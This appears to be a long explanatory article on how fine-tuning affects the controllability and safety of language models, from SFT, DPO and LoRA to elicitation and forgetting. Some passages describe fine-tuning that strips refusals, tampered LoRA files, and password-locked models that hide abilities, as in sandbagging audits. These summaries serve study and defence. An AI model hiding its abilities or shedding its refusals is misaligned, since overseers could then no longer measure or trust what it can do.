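# How fine-tuning changes the controllability and safety of deployed large language models

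## What fine-tuning does to a language model

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished language model. A company takes another firm's model and trains it a little more, using example answers or a way of scoring answers, so that it drafts letters in the house style, for example, or sorts support tickets into the company's own categories. The usual alternative is prompting, which steers the model with text supplied at the time of use (instructions, background documents, worked examples) and leaves the model itself unchanged. Fine-tuning often makes a model more dependable at one task, but it can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change, including the refusals that the original developer trained in.

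A language model is a very large formula whose adjustable numbers, the weights, run into the billions. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the formula gives back a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the formula again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs. A refusal comes about in the same way as a recipe or a line of code: the weights make the opening tokens of a refusal probable after a request of that kind. (Providers often put filters around a model as well, but those are separate software.)

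### How a deployed model comes about

Few companies publish how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of training for its models with 7 and 32 billion weights. The first stage, pre-training, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web text, academic papers and similar material. At each position in the text, the model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Two shorter stages followed. One used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve coding, mathematics and question answering. The other then used 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, to increase the length of text the model can handle.

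A pre-trained language model continues text and does not dependably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following instructions helpfully and safely. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-3 further, first on answers written by contractors and then on the contractors' rankings of the model's own answers. The datasets were far smaller than a pre-training corpus, with about 13,000 prompts for the written answers, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the final reinforcement learning. Yet the contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-weight model with this extra training to that of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 without it.

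Olmo 3 went through the same kind of second stage. For the 32-billion-weight model, pre-training and its two follow-ups took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs. The second stage took about nine days, even though the team ran each step several times to try out settings. Safety training, in which the developer teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably, is also fine-tuning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) classify it this way in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*.

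In everyday use, "fine-tuning" mostly refers to a third stage, in which a downstream developer trains the finished model again on its own data. A downstream developer is a person or firm that adapts and deploys a model another company trained. The model before this further training is the starting model. The second and third stages change the same weights, so a downstream developer who teaches a model to write database queries may also change the weights that produce its refusals, intentionally or not.

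### Training on given answers

The plainest method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), needs pairs of a prompt x and a wanted answer y. The answer is a row of T tokens. The loss, which is the number that training brings down, is the mean of minus the log-probability that the model gave to each of them:

loss = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the model gave the right next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the summed loss. At a probability of 0.05 it adds 3.0, and at 1 it adds nothing. The user's tokens usually don't count toward the loss. For example, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) records settings for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, that average the loss over the assistant's tokens only.

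In each training step, the program takes a handful of examples, computes the loss, and calculates for every weight how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient. The program then moves each weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss, with the distance controlled by a setting called the learning rate. This makes the wanted answers slightly more probable and, since probabilities add up to one, rival answers slightly less probable. A training run repeats this step over the whole file, often more than once.

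Fine-tuning can change a model's responses to prompts outside the training file, because the model uses the same weights to answer every prompt. The loss is computed only on the training examples, so these other changes go unmeasured unless someone tests for them separately.

### Training on preferences and on scores

Preference training replaces the single right answer with a comparison. In the method of Ouyang and colleagues, people rank several answers to a prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of answers that score well. The reward model is only an approximation of human judgment, though, and a model under enough training pressure will drift towards answers that score well and read badly. The standard brake is a KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how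 far one probability distribution lies from another. Training maximises

r(x, y) − β · log [ p_new(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x) ]

where r is the reward and p_SFT belongs to the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. An answer that has become much more probable than it was pays a charge, and β sets the rate. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the penalty in these terms, as a guard against over-optimising the reward model and straying too far from the SFT model.

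Direct preference optimization (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, drops the separate reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024) summarises it as a loss built on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that one is preferred. The loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both probabilities are measured against the model at the start of this training stage, and β again limits how far the model moves from that starting point.

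Reinforcement fine-tuning also trains the model on a reward, which the downstream developer defines. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the platform draws several answers to each prompt from the model, a grader scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely before the cycle repeats. The grader can be a program that checks for an exact string or another model with a marking scheme. Nobody supplies the right answer word for word, so the method suits tasks where a good result is easy to check but hard to write out.

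Unlike SFT, the method cannot teach a task at which the starting model never succeeds, because all the model's answers score the same and there is nothing to reinforce. OpenAI tells customers that a success rate of 0% rules the method out. Lucky guesses also do damage, because the update strengthens whatever faulty reasoning preceded the right answer. A KL penalty can apply here too. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* lists a coefficient of 0.01 for the reinforcement stages of OLMo 2. That looks like a light restraint, but the coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

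### LoRA: training a small addition

All these methods can update every weight, but that is expensive, and each fine-tuned version is then as large as the original. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition. Most of a model's weights sit in rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices. For one such matrix W₀, LoRA uses

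W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

Training keeps W₀ fixed and changes only B, which is tall and narrow, and A, which is short and wide. The rank r is the width of B and the height of A, and the constant α scales what is added to W₀. B starts as all zeros, so at the first step the model behaves exactly like the starting model.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. With r = 16, B and A each have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so LoRA trains 131,072, or 0.78% of the full matrix. On GPT-3, with a rank of 4 and only some of the matrices adapted, Hu and colleagues shrank the file for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions need about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, while full copies would need 35 terabytes. This makes it cheaper for a company to host many versions, and Microsoft uses LoRA for the fine-tuning it sells.

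The 0.78% refers to how many numbers are trained. It does not limit how much the model's behaviour can change, because the product BA is itself a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and can alter every entry of W₀. The low rank does restrict the pattern of those alterations.

Researchers still disagree about whether that restriction hurts performance. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or outperformed full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) collects later comparisons that are less favorable to LoRA. Across more than 100 tasks on T5-base, a small model, LoRA averaged 1.96 points lower than full fine-tuning. On Llama-2-7B, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning at ranks of 16 and 64, while rank 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pre-training. Other work in the same collection found no gap on LLaMA 7B once LoRA was applied to every linear layer. The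 choice of layers, rank and learning rate probably explains much of the disagreement, so a result from one LoRA set-up may not hold for another.

### Who holds the weights

What a provider can see and stop depends on how the downstream developer gets at the model. There are three main arrangements.

With a self-serve interface, the customer uploads a training file and the provider trains the model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. The provider also hosts the finished model and never gives the customer the weights, so it can intervene at every stage. OpenAI, which began to close its self-serve service in May 2026, automatically screens data for reinforcement fine-tuning before training. It tests finished models in 13 categories of harm, such as self-harm instructions and illicit advice, and blocks deployment if too many answers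 in any category fail. On Azure, Microsoft likewise stops a job if the training data contains harmful content above a set severity, and tests the resulting model before the customer can deploy it. Providers can also check customers' identities. According to *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the Alignment Forum, access to reinforcement fine-tuning required photographs of an identity document and of the account holder's face.

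Under a managed contract, the provider's staff build the model with the customer. OpenAI has offered custom models built with its researchers, alongside the self-serve interface it opened in August 2023. Staff who handle the data can notice problems that an automated screen would miss, and they can refuse the job. Their level of scrutiny depends on the contract, which outsiders can rarely read.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and alter it. The developer sees neither the data used to fine-tune it nor the altered model. OpenAI does not serve its open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, through its API; users run them on their own machines or with another host. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals, and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access.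 Because its control ends at release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model beforehand as an attacker might, to see how dangerous the result would be. People also share LoRA files separately from the model. Li and colleagues treat this as a distinct route for an attacker, who can publish a tampered file and wait for others to merge it into their models.

### Measuring control and safety

Controllability is how reliably an operator gets the behaviour it intends. Its two parts are default behaviour, which is what the model does without specific instructions, and steerability, which is how far instructions and context at run time can move the model away from that default. A support bot that is polite by default but cannot switch to a terse style on request has good default behaviour but poor steerability.

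Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, measured models' default behaviour separately from how far prompts could shift it. They asked models yes-or-no questions about whether they would say a given statement, for example one expressing agreeableness, to get a baseline for each trait. Then they added a number of principles to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), either all encouraging the trait or all discouraging it, and asked again. Their index is the distance the model moved towards the extreme, divided by the whole distance between the two extremes. As a simplified example, suppose a model shows a trait 70% of the time by default, 85% when steered up and 60% when steered down. The index is then 0.15 upwards and 0.10 downwards, and the upward figure could not exceed 0.30 because the default is already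 70%. Many of the models tested had limited steerability, partly because their defaults were lopsided in this way and partly because they moved more readily in one direction than the other. Fine-tuning can change either the default or how far prompts shift it, so a test of default behaviour alone will miss changes in steerability.

Researchers usually measure safety by the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Many papers call it the attack success rate. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took their requests from HEx-PHI, a standard set of malicious instructions, and used the HarmBench classifier to judge automatically whether each output was harmful. Before any fine-tuning, the rate was 1.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 12.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 23.6% for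 Mistral-7B-Instruct. Because these starting rates differ so much, a fine-tuned model's rate means little without the rate for its starting model. Fine-tuning can raise the rate even when the training data is harmless.

Two very different models can also get the same score. A model that refuses every request, even harmless ones, gets a perfect zero. A model so damaged by training that it answers a dangerous question with gibberish may also get a zero if the judge looks for harmful content, but a judge that looks only for refusals would count the gibberish as compliance.

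Zhang and colleagues do not adjust their reported rates for the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the others. A model that actually complies with 1% of harmful requests would score about 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, while one that complies with half of them would score 48.5%. Errors of that size could not explain a jump from a few per cent to fifty, but they could account for the whole difference between 1% and 3%.

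## What fine-tuning can do that prompting cannot

Prompting and fine-tuning often serve the same purpose. A company that wants short answers in a fixed format can ask for them in the system prompt or train the model on a few hundred examples. A prompt is easier to write and quicker to change, so fine-tuning is worth doing when a prompt can't do the job, does it unreliably, or costs more to run.

### What a prompt can reach

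Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how far inputs can steer a system. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied it to prompting. Take a model with fixed weights and a text x that the operator can't change, such as a user's question. The operator may put a prompt u of at most k tokens in front of it. The reachable set contains every output y that at least one such prompt would produce:

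R_k(x) = { y : some u of at most k tokens makes the model continue u + x with y }

*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) distinguishes prompting, which searches the reachable set of a fixed model, from fine-tuning, which changes that set. Fine-tuning can add outputs that no short prompt would have produced, and it can remove others.

Bhargava and colleagues proved a limit on how far a prompt can control the output of a single attention layer, the component of a model in which tokens exchange information. The fixed text x contributes to the layer's output, and the prompt has to cancel any part of that contribution that leads away from the target. The most that k prompt tokens can cancel grows in proportion to k, so if that part is larger, no prompt of that length will work. Whether a similar limit holds for a whole model is still an open question.

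In tests on whole models, the reachable set was large. The tests used 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each passage, a program searched for a prompt that would make the model continue with the token that actually came next. With prompts of up to 10 tokens, the search succeeded over 97% of the time on Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. When the targets were instead drawn evenly from the whole range between the most and least likely tokens, it succeeded only 46% of the time on Falcon-7b. Both figures are lower bounds, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists.

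The 97% result is weak evidence that a prompt can hold a behaviour across thousands of conversations. The search program knew the wanted token in advance and built a separate prompt for each passage. An operator has to write a single prompt that works for nearly every conversation before any user has typed anything, which is far harder than finding a different prompt for each passage.

The experiment also stopped after one token. If each token independently had a 99.9% chance of being acceptable, all the tokens in a 300-token answer would be acceptable only about 74% of the time. The model also always picked its most probable token, while deployed models usually draw at random from the likely ones. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) argue in *Taming AI Bots* that a well-trained model can reach any meaning with some small probability, and they define a stricter standard, almost certain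 reachability. Their proof that models can also meet this standard depends on idealised assumptions about training and covers only meaningful sentences.

### Habits that hold without a prompt

Often, a prompt could probably already get the output a company wants, and fine-tuning makes that output the default. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 40.8% of 200 school mathematics problems when given only the question. The paper's method then used 16 worked solutions to change the model's weights directly, without ordinary training. The altered model solved 59.1% from the question alone and reasoned through nearly every answer. Adding "Let's think step by step" to its prompt brought no further gain (58.4%). The original model often reasoned unprompted too, so the change seems to have made it do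 so more consistently.

An operator can't lose a fine-tuned habit by accident, for instance when a software fault leaves the instructions out of a call. The habit is also harder to correct, because a fault in the weights needs another training run or a return to an earlier version, while anyone with access can fix a faulty prompt in minutes. But easy editing can also be dangerous. Dingler recounts how, in May 2025, one unreviewed change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok put politically charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations.

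### Examples, facts and skills

Examples in a prompt must be sent with every call and fit within the model's context limit. A fine-tuning dataset can hold a hundred thousand examples, none of which take up space in the context when the model is in use. Malikussaid and Nuha (2025), in *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis*, argue that chemistry needs this larger set of examples because the few in a prompt can't convey a whole field. In their early tests on 100 chemical tasks, the general-purpose model Ministral-8B proposed implausible reactions in 68% of cases and impossible structures in 42%. They report large improvements after LoRA fine-tuning. Their comparison of two fine-tuned models with the same models untuned shows that training helps, but not how much a long, carefully built prompt would have helped.

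Prompting works better than fine-tuning when a model has only a few examples to learn from. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) note that a model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, while fine-tuning often needs hundreds or thousands before the model can generalize to new cases. Prompts can also hold hundreds of examples, but longer prompts don't always work better. For their largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, partly because the documents were repetitive and partly because longer text confused the model.

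In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash was given the same facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. One dataset described fictional celebrities. For some of them, every training sentence put the name before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model had to rate the right name above three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was almost always right. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences, it scored close to zero, worse than guessing, because it always preferred names that had come at the end of a training sentence.

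The gap was narrower when the team replaced the celebrities with comparisons between nonsense words, though the prompt still beat fine-tuning. It was also narrower when the reversed facts belonged to a larger, connected body of knowledge, in this case 110 categories of animals and objects under invented names. Fine-tuning did better than chance on some of those facts. Neither method helped much with a category when the training material gave only one fact about it.

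Lampinen and colleagues also found a remedy. They had a language model write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences from the training documents, and added these to the training file. This brought fine-tuning roughly level with prompting on the celebrity test and put it ahead in many of the tests on animals and objects. So fine-tuning can teach a model facts it can use flexibly, provided the training file includes their consequences. The study tested only one model, which is now old, and used mostly made-up facts. It has little bearing on tone or format, which don't require the model to reason backwards from its training data.

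### Prompts written by a search program

Comparisons of this kind depend on how good the prompt is, and people no longer have to write prompts by hand. Prompt optimisation automatically searches for wording that scores well on a set of test cases. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used version. The program tries the current prompt on a few tasks and records each attempt in full, including the model's reasoning and any messages from the scoring software, such as a compiler error. A language model reads the record and proposes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on those tasks, the program adds it to a pool and tests it on a larger set. It then picks the next prompt to revise from those that did best on at least one case, which keeps the search from focusing on a single early success.

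The team compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that raises the probability of answers scoring above their group's average. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task and changed the weights through LoRA, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts and did not change the weights.

| Task | Starting model | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 |
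| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 |
| AIME-2025 (contest mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 |

GEPA's lead comes mostly from the two document tasks, where the original prompts were extremely bare. One listed only the input and output fields, while the optimised version explained that the job was to search for documents the previous search had missed. GRPO used only scores, whereas GEPA also used written feedback. The result is good evidence that a team should explain the task properly before paying for reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence about what a model can learn through weight updates. On contest mathematics, where there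 is less to explain, GRPO did better, though the benchmark, AIME-2025, has only 30 problems.

Prompt optimisation also works on models whose weights the customer can't access. GEPA raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini from 53.03 to 65.22, and prompts it had optimised on Qwen3 8B still raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by 9 points. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) reports the same pattern for grammar correction, where optimised prompts help most on the model they were tuned for but often carry over to others. A LoRA file, by contrast, works only with the model it was made for.

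However, *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes prompt optimisers as often unstable from one task or model to the next. *p1* (2026) links their success to how the scores vary, which makes sense because a search can't choose between wordings that all score alike. Agrawal and colleagues also ran their own search in reverse, looking for harmless-seeming text that would make a prompt perform worse. Adding a few lines of trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. Most answers ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number. This was a deliberate worst case, but the prompt still contained the task description and the formatting rule.

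### Specialised models against strong prompts

*VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison on Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The team tested seven commercial models and eleven smaller open ones, including four fine-tuned for Verilog. They ran each model under ten prompting set-ups, which combined structured output, a rewrite of the specification, step-by-step reasoning and three worked examples in different ways. They drew 20 answers per task and estimated how often at least one of ten would be correct, a measure called pass@10. Of the two benchmarks, Verilog Eval v2 simulates each circuit on test inputs, and VeriThoughts checks by formal proof that the circuit matches a reference design.

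Collini and colleagues compared fine-tuned models given a plain prompt with their starting models given whichever prompt suited each best. On the VeriThoughts benchmark, the two models fine-tuned on VeriThoughts data consistently outperformed their prompted starting models, while the two VeriReason models, which were trained with rewards for passing simulations, gained little. On Verilog Eval v2, the smaller model of each pair gained substantially. Fine-tuning therefore beat prompting mainly where the test resembled the training, and the researchers suspect that the VeriThoughts models fit their own benchmark too closely.

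Collini and colleagues used GEPA to optimise prompts for Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4.1 nano, but the resulting prompts scored about the same as a good structured prompt. A longer search produced prompts that looked better but did not lead to better circuits. The researchers conclude that prompting has a capacity ceiling, meaning that no wording can supply hardware knowledge that the model lacks. That would explain the result, but so would GEPA being poorly suited to this task, and two models are too few to tell.

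The Verilog study also tests a common reason for fine-tuning, to make a small, cheap model as good as a large one at a single job. Ouyang and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3 is the classic evidence that this works, but their large model had not been trained to follow instructions. The large models in the Verilog study had been, and the commercial ones as a group stayed ahead across both benchmarks. The best open model on Verilog Eval v2, Qwen2.5-14B, had no special Verilog training. Still, the 7-billion-weight VeriThoughts model had one of the best combined results among the small models, which could matter to a chip designer who can't send confidential designs to an outside provider.

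Collini and colleagues advise teams to try everything they can with prompting before they fine-tune, and the other experiments support that order. Prompting is the better choice when examples are few, when the model must draw inferences from the facts it is given, or when those facts change often (a new price list can go into the prompt the same day). People can also check a prompt for mistakes by reading it, which they can't do with a LoRA file. When Dingler ran GEPA on eight support tickets, the winning prompt contained stray reasoning and broke off in the middle of a guideline. The program missed both faults, but anyone who read the prompt could have seen them.

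### What a long prompt costs

Providers charge for every input token, so a company pays for its instructions and examples again with each call. If fine-tuning makes n prompt tokens unnecessary, the training cost F pays for itself after

N = F / (n · p · (1 − d))

calls, where p is the price per input token and d is any discount on repeated text.

Suppose, using hypothetical prices, that training costs $500 and removes 2,800 tokens per call at $1 per million tokens. Each call then saves $0.0028, and the training pays for itself after about 179,000 calls. Many providers charge less for text that stays the same from call to call, because their servers can store part of the computation. With a 90% discount on those tokens, the saving drops to $0.00028 per call and the break-even point rises to about 1.8 million calls. At 10,000 calls a day, breaking even takes about 18 days without the discount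 and six months with it.

Other costs raise the figure further. If preparing and testing the data takes $5,000 of staff time, the total cost and the number of calls are both eleven times as high. If the provider charges even $0.0003 more per call for a fine-tuned model, the discounted saving disappears. The company may also have to train again when it moves to a newer model.

Developers can also shorten the prompt instead of fine-tuning. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA's prompts, which consist mostly of instructions, were up to 9.2 times shorter than those of a rival optimiser that includes worked examples. Cutting 2,800 tokens to about 300 would achieve most of the saving without any training. Shorter prompts also reduce delay, since the model must process the prompt before it starts to answer. Fine-tuning only to cut costs therefore makes most sense for a stable, high-volume task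 whose prompt nobody has managed to shorten.

### Using both together

A fine-tuned model still receives a prompt, so in practice the two methods combine. Lampinen and colleagues used prompting to write better training data. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) alternates between the two methods. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, and at regular intervals GEPA revises the prompt to suit the updated model. On a hard version of HoVer, this reached 22.9% accuracy after 300 training steps. Optimising the prompt once and then training the weights reached 18.7%, and accuracy was about the same (18.5%) when that single round of optimisation used as much compute as the alternating method.

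The prompt and weights had become fitted to each other. In a separate comparison, the model trained this way scored 21.2% with its own prompt and 17.9% with a prompt optimised for the starting model. A company that fine-tunes a model but keeps the prompt it optimised for the original may therefore lose some of the improvement from fine-tuning.

The Verilog study found much larger losses. Combining structured output with step-by-step reasoning helped most of the general-purpose models. But when prompts contained no worked examples, the two VeriThoughts models did worse with all four prompt variants that Collini and colleagues tested than with the plain prompt, losing between 17 and 39 percentage points in pass@10 across both benchmarks. The researchers attributed this to training on one rigid format, which they said left the models poor at anything except writing the circuit straight away.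 DeepSeek Coder V2, which had no special Verilog training, also lost 34 points on the VeriThoughts benchmark under the structured prompt, so fine-tuning isn't the only possible cause of such a drop. But DeepSeek recovered fully once the prompt also asked for reasoning, while the VeriThoughts models did not.

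## Abilities gained and abilities lost

One training run can improve some abilities and damage others, as it did with the VeriThoughts models, and both changes are easy to misread. A score can rise because the model learned something new or because training brought out an ability it already had, and it can fall because the model lost an ability or no longer uses it.

A company may need only a handful of examples to bring out an ability the model already has. It usually needs far more data to teach the model a new ability, and reinforcement fine-tuning may not be able to teach it at all.

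### Hidden abilities that come back

It is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because nobody can try every prompt. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities. They fine-tuned models on a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and on a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. The resulting models performed well only with the password. The team then fine-tuned them again, never using the password, and measured how much of the hidden performance returned.

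For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the locked models' hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a worked solution. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also recovered ability in the others. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often stayed far below their own hidden level, however many examples they had.

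The team also tried training without demonstrations, using only a score for each answer. In each round the model attempted 640 problems, and the team trained it on the best 64 answers. This recovered most of the programming ability. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that got few answers right, which left little to reinforce.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) again restored the full performance of password-locked models by training them on one correct demonstration. The same training sometimes improved models with nothing hidden, so a higher score afterward doesn't prove that a model was hiding an ability. Both studies used deliberately hidden abilities, which may be easier to recover than abilities that no prompt happens to bring out. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models in the locked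 state from the beginning, unlocking them took two to four times as much data.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Researchers have argued most about reinforcement learning, because any new skill has to come from the model's own attempts. The usual test compares the model before and after training at different numbers of attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

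pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a starting model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, while the trained model solves A 60% of the time and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 30% and the starting model 6%. With 128 attempts per problem, the starting model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so it averages 96%, while the trained model averages only 50% because it never solves B.

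Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in every mathematics benchmark and model family they tested. On one benchmark, Minerva, a 32-billion-weight starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the team read the starting model's reasoning on 25 hard school problems that it rarely solved, they found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report by practitioners, describes a milder version, in which reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points and lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by about three.

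The change in behaviour can also be small. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base, which solved 10.0% of 120 contest problems on a single attempt, with a reinforcement-trained version that solved 19.3%. They let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% alone. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens can bring a base model close to its reinforcement-trained counterpart.

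A model that already knows the individual steps can learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who trained models on single functions, f and g, and withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models the combination, and they could apply it in new settings. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. The models then solved longer problems and used solution structures that had not appeared in training. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model solved 78% of chains of three linked problems after reinforcement learning on pairs, compared with 58% after reinforcement learning on single problems. That comparison doesn't show whether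 the starting model could have solved the chains with many more attempts.

Other experiments found no such effect. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had mastered the individual parts of a problem but had never seen them combined did not improve at all through reinforcement learning. Models that had seen two-part problems during supervised fine-tuning did learn to solve three- to five-part problems. *OMEGA* (2025) reports strong gains on separate mathematical skills, but these gains rarely carried over to problems that required two skills together.

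Qu offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. Even a model that can do every step needs an occasional success on the whole task before there is anything to reinforce. In tests on three small models, some that could carry out every step reliably still failed to learn the combination, because training never sampled a full solution. A modest number of worked combinations gave them a few successes, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains. This suggests a check that a company can make before it pays for training:

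- If the starting model sometimes solves the whole task, reinforcement learning can make success more frequent.
- If it can do each step but never the whole, it probably needs worked examples of the combination first.
- If it fails at the steps themselves, it needs training data that teaches them.

Supervised fine-tuning is less restricted because the training answers can come from outside the model. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions could solve problems it had previously failed to solve even with many attempts.

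Theory also gives a reason to expect limits. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, training that scores only final answers may need exponentially many scored attempts to improve much on the starting model, though real tasks may be far from the worst case. Qu also cites work by Bansal and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning, applied directly to models that had not finished pre-training, improved results whether the models were given few attempts or many. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods of early 2025 and suggested that larger-scale training, or training in which a model acts over many turns, could produce new abilities.

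An ability that appears once in 100,000 attempts is useless to a company, so making it reliable is a gain even if the ability is not new. The distinction between new and existing abilities matters more to someone assessing what other people could do with a model, because a model that scores low under ordinary prompting may still have an ability that a little training would bring out.

### Training in new facts

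A fact that is missing from the weights can't be elicited, so fine-tuning has to teach it. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) reports that when Gekhman and colleagues tested this in 2024, models learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than facts they already knew. Once the models had learned the unfamiliar facts, they hallucinated more, meaning that they more often stated false things as though they were true.

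A likely reason is that a training file of unfamiliar facts gives confident answers to questions the starting model could not answer, and contains no examples of admitting ignorance. The model can therefore learn both the facts and a habit of answering every question confidently, including questions the file doesn't cover, whether or not it has the information.

In later work, Lampinen and colleagues found that adding rephrasings and reversals to the training files helped the model use its new facts more flexibly. Shi and colleagues still describe fine-tuning as an inefficient way to add knowledge, and cite a 2024 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues in which retrieval did better. Retrieval means looking up relevant documents and putting them in the prompt. It doesn't change the weights, so it can't cause the model to forget anything.

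### How forgetting happens

Forgetting is the loss of abilities or habits the starting model had, caused by training on something else. It happens because all tasks share the same weights, but the gradient comes only from the examples in the training file.

Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the new data and g_old the gradient on some older task. After a small step with learning rate η, the loss on the older task is approximately

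L_old(after) ≈ L_old(before) − η · (g_new · g_old)

The older task improves if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, which makes their dot product positive, and gets worse if they point in opposing directions, which makes it negative. Ordinary fine-tuning never computes the older task's gradient, g_old, so it does nothing to avoid steps that harm that task.

A single fine-tuning step does little damage, but a run may take thousands of steps, and the ordinary loss doesn't penalize drift from the original model. As the drift accumulates, the model's answers can change on prompts that have little to do with the fine-tuning data.

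Most remedies put the missing information back. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, who treat the loss of refusals as a kind of forgetting, describe several of them. One, A-GEM, keeps some examples of the older task and uses them to compute g_old. If the product of the gradients is negative, the program removes the conflicting part of the update:

g_new − [(g_new · g_old) / ‖g_old‖²] · g_old

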